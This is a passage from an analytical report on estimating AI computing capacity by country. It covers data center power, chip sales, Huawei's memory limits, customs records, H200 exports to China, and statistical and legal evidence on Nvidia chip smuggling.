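It can be hard to tell whether two sources are independent. On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW of capacity. That is 103 MW per building, the same IT power that Crusoe had reported earlier. The match may not be independent confirmation, because Oracle owns the chips in Crusoe's buildings and both companies may be quoting the same design. Oracle's statement is better evidence that six buildings were ready than that each could supply 103 MW.

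### From megawatts to computing power

Power records, like satellite images, don't show which chips a site contains, so even a perfect figure in megawatts leaves its computing power uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates show how much this matters from one site to another. The last column is the computing capacity divided by the IT power:

| Site | Chips (estimated) | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
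|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 560 |
| Google Omaha | Google TPUs | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 840 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| Google Omaha, 2028 (projected) | Google TPUs, including newer ones | 395 MW | 904,000 H100e | 2,300 |
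| Stargate Shackelford (projected) | Nvidia R200 and R300 | 1,400 MW | 3,623,000 H100e | 2,600 |

Zhangbei and Horinger have almost the same power, but Horinger has two and a half times the computing capacity. Nvidia slowed down the H20 chip to satisfy American export rules but kept its fast memory. That memory helps when running models for users, so the H100e figure somewhat understates the chip's usefulness. These estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, updated in July 2026, gives the site a quarter of the 130,000 H100e that Epoch AI's list had given it only a month earlier.

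The ranking of sites can change too. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW, well above Abilene's 824 MW, but Abilene has more computing capacity. Colossus 2 is first on both measures, with 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e. (That is more than Epoch AI projected in June, and it reduces Ulanqab to about 8% of Colossus 2.)

Newer chips usually do more computing per megawatt, but not always. Epoch AI expects Horinger's sixth building to contain Huawei's new Ascend 950DT, so its 135 MW should add only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per MW. The campus's power would double between 2026 and 2028, while its computing capacity, measured in H100e, would grow by about three-quarters.

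Someone who knew only that a site had 170 MW of IT power could therefore put its capacity anywhere from 32,000 H100e to about 440,000, the figure at Shackelford's projected ratio. The range is narrower for a Chinese site if its chips are Huawei's or ones Nvidia could legally sell there. The three Chinese sites in the table differ by a factor of three. That range would be too low for a site with many smuggled Nvidia chips.

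### Capacity and consumption

These figures describe what a site can support, which may be more than it uses. To find actual use, an analyst needs the electricity consumed over some period. Dividing that by the number of hours in the period gives the average power.

Caixin Global (2026) reported a rare Chinese figure of this kind. According to Ulanqab's statistics bureau, internet data services in the city used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, or about 920 MW on average. That was 85.2% more than a year earlier, when the average must have been about 500 MW. The total covers many sites and includes cooling and ordinary servers, so it can't be reliably converted into a number of AI chips. But because it measures electricity used, and empty buildings use very little, it mostly reflects sites in operation.

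In Ulanqab, the VNET campus should reach 700 MW of IT power in 2027, and Envision plans up to 800 MW at Galaxy. Together they would need more power than all of the city's data centers drew on average in early 2026.

Power consumption is also ambiguous. A site with 200 MW of capacity that draws only 80 MW may be missing most of its chips, or it may have all of them and be leaving many idle. A rival government worried about a sudden push to train a powerful model would want to know the site's capacity, since idle chips could be put to use quickly. Consumption would matter more to a government checking compliance with an agreement to limit current training.

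### When plans don't become buildings

The records that appear earliest are also the most likely to describe projects nobody will build. A developer may request grid connections in several places and use only one, or apply before it has customers or money. The long queue of requests in Texas, which drew attention in August 2026, includes such speculative projects, so its total is a poor forecast of demand.

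Analysts disagree about how much of the planned data center capacity in the United States is under construction. Sightline Climate estimated that about 12 GW was due to open in 2026, but that only about 5 GW of it was under construction. SemiAnalysis replied that two cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They disagree even though these buildings already exist in some form and American records are unusually open.

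Individual sites also fall behind forecasts. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of total power in July 2026, but its current timeline puts that around November 2026. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists the Shackelford site, 20 km from Abilene, at 0 MW in July 2026, even though its projected computing capacity is more than three times Abilene's.

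In the best-known Chinese example, from July 2025, Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify 39 data centers planned for the western deserts of Xinjiang and Qinghai, which were to house more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The Decoder reports that about 70% of the planned capacity was to go into a single complex near the city of Yiwu. That complex would have about 80,000 H100e, the same as Horinger today. But one of the most ambitious projects, by the energy company Nyocor, was to start with only about 2,000 chips.

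The documents didn't explain how anyone would get the chips. The blogger skybrian, in *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, quotes Bloomberg's caveat that it had found no evidence that China had amassed that many or could do so. American officials familiar with smuggling investigations told Bloomberg that they knew of no network capable of gathering 100,000 chips and sending them to one place. Construction at Yiwu showed that the project was more than paperwork, but it is weak evidence about chips. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* presents the plan as accomplished, although the article questions whether China can get the chips. Nobody seems to have published a later satellite check of whether the complex was completed as planned.

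Plans to use Chinese chips avoid the export controls but are limited by chip production. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia meant to reach roughly a gigawatt, on a schedule that depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Under Epoch AI's assumptions for the same chip at Horinger, 160,000 chips would provide nearly 80,000 H100e and need about 280 MW of IT power, less than a third of the gigawatt.

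The largest claim concerns Z.AI, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that the company had finished a 1 GW data center using only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* notes that the source didn't disclose the site's location, cost or chip supplier. Without a location, outside analysts can't check the claim against satellite images, and no one seems to have published such a check. The company's share price still jumped after the report (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*).

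The claim can be tested without a picture. At Horinger's ratio, 1 GW of IT power would mean about 480,000 H100e, or closer to 340,000 if the gigawatt includes cooling and other loads. Filling the site would take roughly 450,000 to 630,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, but Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's 2025 shipments to all customers at about 812,000 AI chips. Cost is also a problem. Epoch AI's cost model gives about $38 billion for a gigawatt of IT power, two-thirds of it for servers and networks, while Z.AI was on course for annual revenue of about $1 billion. Z.AI may well have finished the buildings and the power supply, but it is much less likely to have filled the site with chips.

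If it had, the United States would still have the largest site, but by a much smaller margin. Colossus 2 has about 12 times the computing capacity of Ulanqab, but it would have only three or four times that of a full Z.AI site. To measure the gap, an American official would need to know how many chips are in the Z.AI site, and no public record gives the number.

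## Counting chips through sales, customs and production figures

Chips leave records that don't depend on finding the buildings that hold them. Their makers report revenue from selling them, and customs offices record many of them at the border. An analyst can use these records to estimate a country's whole computing stock without locating a single data center. The account has four entries:

National stock = lawful imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − retired chips

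Computing power that a country's companies rent abroad belongs on a separate line, because the chips are in another country and usually have a foreign owner. If Huawei puts smuggled memory into a chip it makes in China, the chip counts as domestic production, and listing the memory under smuggling as well would count it twice.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database covering the largest chip designers, does not subtract retired chips because the stock is growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips more than three years old would account for only about 6% of all the computing power ever sold. China's share of the world's computing power has been falling, so its chips are probably older than average, and counting retired chips may overstate its stock slightly.

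### Revenue divided by price

You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, set out how Epoch AI estimates each company's sales. For Nvidia the basic calculation is:

Chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but it rarely splits the figure by model. The team infers the split from what executives say on earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by a price taken from press reports and analysts. For example, analysts thought Nvidia's slowed-down H20 brought in about $12 billion in 2024. At around $12,000 each, that is about a million chips.

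The prices are a weak point because large buyers get discounts, some sales are of complete servers, and reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales therefore span a factor of about two.

Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's model. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

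When the team fixed a bug in its code, the Hopper estimate rose above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the estimate back to about where it had been. Blackwell, where the model was 15% too low, is therefore a fairer test of the model than Hopper. Huang's figures also excluded sales to China, so they support the estimate of the world's chips more than the entry for China's legal imports.

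Google's chips, called TPUs, take more steps to count because Google doesn't sell most of them. It buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Broadcom executives have said that roughly 65% of its AI chip revenue comes from custom processors, and the team attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. The team then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit to get the price. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

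In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about when Google moved from one TPU generation to the next. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but its estimate of their computing power by 36%. Epoch AI now puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, so a revision as large as January's would amount to about 1 million H100e, roughly as much computing power as it thinks Chinese companies had lawfully acquired in total by the end of 2025.

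The estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips starts from two data center campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic. They held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, which the team assumes was about half of the total. The Amazon entry therefore depends partly on satellite images, and so does Epoch AI's estimate of its own coverage, because it uses these sales totals.

Another check is to count the parts that go into the chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of how much advanced silicon, packaging and memory each designer has used. Estimates based on parts can also be wrong. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging supplies to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year, but the estimate by You and colleagues is about 2 million.

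### How memory limits Huawei

For Huawei, Epoch AI mostly combines other analysts' counts, which disagree. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei made about 805,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, most of them the more powerful 910C. The research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000, with the 910C making up only half. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, perhaps because it was counting only chips made entirely in China. (A teardown of a 910C found a processor from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.)

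Epoch AI estimated about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's numbers would come to about 390,000 H100e, below its lower bound.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Most leading AI chips need HBM because a processor is idle while it waits for data, so Huawei can't finish more of these chips than it has memory for. Processor production is a looser limit. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

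The Chinese company CXMT makes most of the country's HBM. Epoch AI starts with SemiAnalysis's estimate of CXMT's production capacity, assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the output, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. With a little more from a smaller producer, XMC, this gives enough Chinese HBM for about 240,000 chips in 2026 at 96 GB per chip, or 160,000 if Huawei shipped only its 144 GB version.

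Huawei's other chips use foreign HBM or a slower kind of memory. The last column below applies each chip's rated speed, so the total differs slightly from Epoch AI's own:

| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 | Approximate output |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 Ascend 950PR | 380,000 H100e |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 Ascend 910C | 330,000 H100e |
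| Chinese HBM | 240,000 Ascend 950DT | 120,000 H100e |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 Ascend 950DT | 40,000 H100e |

Epoch AI expects a total of 1.5 million Huawei chips with 880,000 H100e of computing power. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips with 23 million H100e. Its figure of less than 4% for Huawei comes from these estimates, and even at the extremes of their intervals it would rise only to 6%.

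More than two-fifths of Huawei's output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of this memory to run out this year. But that limit doesn't apply to the 950PR, which makes up half of the chips. The 950PR's share comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and the evidence that the chip doesn't use HBM includes an unconfirmed photograph. If the estimate of Huawei's output is badly wrong, the 950PR is a likely reason.

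Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output could be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028, counting only Chinese HBM. On the same basis, the figure for 2026 is about 0.5%, so Huawei's share would double. The published figure for 2026 is 4% because it includes every source of memory. An American official who compared the published 4% and 1% would see a fall of three-quarters and think that China was falling behind much faster than the forecast implies.

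The choice of unit also matters, because H100e don't measure memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory supplies data, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made HBM would be 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Epoch AI's sales database leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, so its total for China's domestic production is somewhat too low.

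### What customs records count

Sales figures show who bought chips, but customs records are better evidence of where the chips went. Each shipment has a product code, but only the first six digits are standard across countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that these six-digit codes mix AI products with others. The code for processors, for example, covers both AI chips and ordinary ones.

US customs codes have ten digits, and one code is specific to graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia makes. Imports recorded under that code are far lower than Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest. One likely reason is that many chips arrive inside servers, which have a different code.

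*Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to identify which of the ten-digit codes belong to AI infrastructure. It finds that AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, and that Mexico and Taiwan accounted for about half of American trade in them. Mexico is important for both imports and exports, so a chip could leave the United States for assembly in Mexico and come back in a server. An analyst who added up imports without subtracting exports would count that chip twice.

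Epoch AI's imports database, introduced in October 2026, combines customs records from around the world with domestic production figures. The shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China come from this database.

### Where chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Six months earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) had given China a much smaller share. It estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70%.

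Smuggling is probably the main reason for the difference. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and puts China's share at 5% of a world stock of roughly 20 million H100e, or about 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise that share to 8% or 9%. A count based on customs records can include some smuggled chips, because Chinese customs may record a shipment that the exporting country did not. The two estimates also cover different periods, and one counts chips by location, the other by owner.

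An older estimate of China's share was higher still. In May 2025, Epoch AI put it at 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, and the American share at about three-quarters. The Federal Reserve says the Chinese data behind such figures should count as a lower bound, because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is hard to see. But China's share could still be below 15%, since the database was missing American clusters too.

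One organization has published estimates of about 5%, 10% and 15%, which put the American lead at roughly fourteenfold, sevenfold and fivefold. All three support the weak claim. The middle claim requires choosing among them based on what the official wants to know. Ownership matters most for who profits from the chips or can sell them, and location matters for who could seize them in a crisis.

Neither measure shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented computing power to the cloud company that owns it, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate data series on how much computing power the leading developers use. If Oracle rents chips in Malaysia to ByteDance, the chips are in Malaysia and belong to an American company, but the models developed with them are Chinese.

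The amounts may be large. SemiAnalysis has reported that ByteDance is Oracle's biggest customer. The researcher Erich Grunewald expected ByteDance and Oracle's largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, to reach the equivalent of about 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the summer of 2026. A B300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the cluster would have over 600,000 H100e, about 40% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and five times that of the VNET campus in Ulanqab. If the forecast was right and ByteDance has most of the cluster, the largest site serving a Chinese company is outside China.

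ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests a way to look for this rented capacity. It pairs a count of chips from every source with an estimate based on the computing needed to train and run China's models. If China's models needed much more computing than its chips could supply, renting would be one explanation.

Rented computing power is less secure than owned chips, because the owner's government can cut it off. On November 16, 2026, the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centers that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* reports that the rules cover shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and set new requirements for data centers that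 supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing.

The American government should also find this part of China's computing power the easiest to measure, because Oracle knows what it rents to ByteDance and the government can ask. The Chinese government has no similar source for what American companies use.

### Forecasts for 2026 and the H200

Lawful imports have been the hardest entry to forecast this year because they depended on two governments. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100 but similar speed. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January. Sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales to American customers, and each chip had to pass through the United States for testing.

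Beijing was less willing to allow H200 sales. AI Central, a newsletter, says that Chinese customs officers received instructions early in the year to block the chip, and that by April Nvidia had still earned nothing from selling it to China.

Grunewald's forecast for 2026 had assumed that the trade would go ahead. He expected China to acquire chips equal to about 320,000 B300s (90% interval 150,000 to 600,000), or about 800,000 H100e (375,000 to 1.5 million). He expected H200s to provide about 60% of that total, Huawei's Chinese-made chips about 25%, and smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad the rest. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published in August, forecast that Chinese chips would take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market and called successful H200 deliveries highly uncertain.

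Some H200s reached China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending in October, about 2% of its revenue. On November 17 the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

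These figures are hard to reconcile. At about $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 H200s if all of it was spent on them. That is close to the 100,000 that the ten Chinese companies with American approval would have if each had received 10,000. But another 600,000 chips should have cost about $15 billion. Nvidia may have recorded those sales in a different quarter or not yet recorded them, or the Hong Kong figure may be wrong.

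If about 100,000 H200s have reached the mainland, Grunewald's forecast for them was almost five times too high. But his figure for Huawei, about 200,000 H100e, is less than a quarter of the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects. Adding Epoch AI's figure, the 100,000 H200s and his own allowance for the remaining chips gives about 1.1 million H100e, well within his range. His total may turn out about right even though its two largest parts were badly wrong. TrendForce's forecast has done better on the mix so far, since Chinese chips would make up 90% of the combined Huawei and H200 total on these figures.

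If the chips in Hong Kong exist and Beijing lets them in, they would add about 600,000 H100e, or two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for the year, and take the total above the top of Grunewald's range. Nobody could have predicted that increase from satellite images or factory estimates, because it depends on Beijing's decision.

These chips could also be miscounted. A sales database may assign them to China as soon as Nvidia records the sale, even though nobody is using them. American customs may have recorded them as imports when they arrived for testing, so a careless analyst would leave them in the American total. The error would be small for the United States, but 600,000 H100e is a large fraction of China's total.

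### Chinese totals in exaflops

Chinese officials publish totals of their own, usually in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, which sounds easy to convert into H100e. The difficulty, as with the Urumqi tender, is that the answer depends on the type of operation. As a rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. Here is what a total of 1,000 exaflops could mean:

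| Type of operation counted | Equivalent capacity |
|---|---|
| 8-bit, at advertised speeds that assume sparsity | 250,000 H100e |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 505,000 H100e |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 1,010,000 H100e |
| 32-bit, without sparsity | 2,020,000 H100e |

The same official number could therefore describe a country with a quarter of a million H100e or one with 2 million.

Even if the officials specify the type of operation, the total may include equipment that Epoch AI doesn't count, such as ordinary servers, or data centers that are still waiting for chips. Two provinces may also follow different rules, and then no single conversion would work for their sum. To convert an official total properly, an analyst would need to know how many of each chip model are installed, and with that information they wouldn't need the total in exaflops.

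## Estimating smuggled chips

Smuggling is the least certain part of estimates of China's computing stock. Smugglers lie to American suppliers and foreign customs officers about where chips are going, so export records don't reliably show how many reach China. They have less to hide once the chips arrive, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore estimates the number of smuggled chips twice, once from chips diverted from lawful channels and once from chips on sale in China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

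### Two routes to one number

The first method starts from twelve alleged smuggling cases in 2024 and 2025. The smallest involves a college student and six chips, and the largest involves $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounts this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

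The second route ignores most of the individual cases and estimates the size of the Chinese market:

Smuggled chips = (number of sellers × chips per seller) ÷ share of smuggled chips that sellers handle

Epoch AI adapted this approach from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The number of sellers comes from news reports. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. If 75 sellers sold 1,500 chips each, they would sell about 112,000 chips a year. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers and Chinese companies arrange the rest themselves, so the total in this example would be about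 137,000.

The assumptions for 2025 are looser, partly because fewer reporters were counting sellers. Epoch AI also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US government had blocked Nvidia's H20 and a single reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. For the two years combined, this method gives an estimate of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

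Epoch AI combined the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the first, and got an overall median of 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined range is narrower than the second route's, and its lower end is higher than either route's, because averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. But their errors may well be in the same direction, since five of the twelve cases are evidence for both routes and both depend heavily on a few newspapers. If reporters missed a large part of the trade, both estimates could be too low, so the combined range is probably somewhat too narrow.

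There are two other main public estimates, which Epoch AI compares with its own:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, building on CNAS | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

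For the two years combined, Epoch AI's chip count is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of computing power is 47% higher. The gap in computing power is larger mainly because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS model, so the general agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

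An earlier forecast suggests how wrong such ranges can be. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected hundreds of controlled chips to reach China that year. They estimated that a determined effort could smuggle 5,500 in 2025, with a 95% interval from 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 280,000 chips, above the top of that range. Grunewald and Aird did foresee the method that investigators now suspect, in which a cloud company in a third country buys chips in bulk and sends many of them on to China.

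### Why the detection rate matters most

The detection rate is the share of smuggling that has come to light. The first route depends on it in a simple way:

Total smuggled = alleged quantity × share that arrived ÷ detection rate

If investigators allege that smugglers diverted 100,000 chips, and 80% of those reached China, then 80,000 known chips arrived. The total depends on how many others nobody noticed:

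| Detection rate | Chips smuggled in total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 100,000 |
| 25% | 320,000 |
| 10% | 800,000 |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the answer changes eightfold.

A rough version of Epoch AI's calculation shows the same effect. Epoch AI assumes that half to all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, as did none to all of the chips missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Taking the midpoints, adding the other ten cases and subtracting 20% for inaccurate reports gives about 150,000 H100e. Dividing that by detection rates of 80%, 25% and 10% gives roughly 190,000, 610,000 and 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full simulation has an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection alone can produce almost all of its width.

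The evidence for the detection rate is weak. Epoch AI's median of 25% draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It reasons that chip smuggling, with its shell companies and false paperwork, resembles financial fraud more than drug smuggling. It also argues that detection should be easier than stopping chips at the border, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. Both points are sensible, but neither is a measurement of chip smuggling. Epoch AI also gives its range inconsistently, as 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a footnote.

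Detecting a quarter of the schemes could also mean detecting far more or less than a quarter of the chips, because schemes vary in size. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and Supermicro alone accounts for half. American prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges only six weeks before Epoch AI published its estimate. Without those charges, the list's total in H100e would have been half as large, even though the number of chips in China would have been the same.

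More cases have appeared since. In October 2026, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. If the $300 million bought as much computing power per dollar as in the Supermicro case, the servers would provide about 17,000 H100e, or 6% of Epoch AI's original list. Multiplying that figure by four and adding it to the total would be a mistake, because Epoch AI had already assumed that most smuggling was undetected, and this case may be part of that. New cases should raise the estimate only if they appear faster, or are larger, than the assumed detection rate implies.

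### What the courts have established

The courts have established that people smuggle chips to China, but much less about the quantity of chips. In a joint statement in November, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Some of those cases have produced guilty pleas, but a charge or plea often covers a conspiracy without establishing how many chips arrived.

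In the case of Hao Global, a company near Houston, the headline figure is about three times the value of the chips thought to have reached China. Its owner, Alan Hsu, pleaded guilty in what prosecutors called the first conviction for diverting AI chips. The headline of KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) gives the value of the whole scheme. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* explains that Hsu bought or tried to buy that amount, and that prosecutors think about $50 million worth reached China. Epoch AI sensibly includes only the 1,776 chips believed to have arrived.

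The Supermicro case matters far more to the total. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges in March against Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Steven Chang, a sales manager, and Willy Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers and that most of them went on to China. They give a specific amount only for April and May of 2025, when they allege $510 million worth reached China. By Epoch AI's conversion, $510 million worth of servers is about 29,000 H100e, and $2.5 billion worth is about 141,000.

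Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave November 2 as Liaw's trial date, but there seems to be no public report of a verdict. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as unproven in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

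Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed. It also somewhat supports the assumption that smuggling can go unnoticed for a long time. Prosecutors say the conspirators showed inspectors dummy servers instead of the real ones, which had already gone to China. According to Tom's Hardware, workers used hair dryers to remove serial numbers from the real servers and put them on the dummies.

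The evidence about Megaspeed is weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 chips, most of them probably Blackwells, would provide about 111,000 H100e. But they could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't check, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

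In November, the Justice and Commerce Departments described their investigation of Megaspeed (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce had opened it in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal side, but neither department announced charges. A week later, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any took place.

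The most specific public allegation is the Wall Street Journal's report, summarized in ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026), that some of Megaspeed's servers went to a technology company in Shanghai. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that the company's equipment left his country, and Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips. A credible count, checked against serial numbers, would improve Epoch AI's estimate more than a conviction would.

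Several smaller cases are also unresolved. In Singapore, Li Ming still faces fraud charges over servers that prosecutors say went to Malaysia and then to a destination they haven't identified. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a fifth person on November 13, in a case involving 917 servers. Those servers came from Aperia, a company already on Epoch AI's list, so adding them as a new case could count the same chips twice. The list may contain other overlaps, since the Wall Street Journal says Li was deeply involved in Megaspeed.

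Taiwanese prosecutors charged eight people in August over the sale of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案*, a court report, says the last 56 were about to leave for Japan when customs officers demanded an export permit. At most 74 servers, or 57% of the headline figure, could therefore have reached China. One defendant, a project manager at the company that rented out space for the servers, denies the charges and compares his employer to a landlord.

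C4ADS, a research organization in Washington, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for evidence. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e would have cost about $12 billion at Supermicro prices, so these shipments are worth roughly 0.1% of that amount. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention, and says its figures almost certainly understate the trade. Its findings are useful evidence of who buys restricted chips and by what routes, but very little can be learned from them about the total.

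### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Trade records offer a check that doesn't depend on prosecutors or reporters. The exporting and importing countries normally both record a shipment, so analysts can compare their records, an approach known as mirror trade data. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

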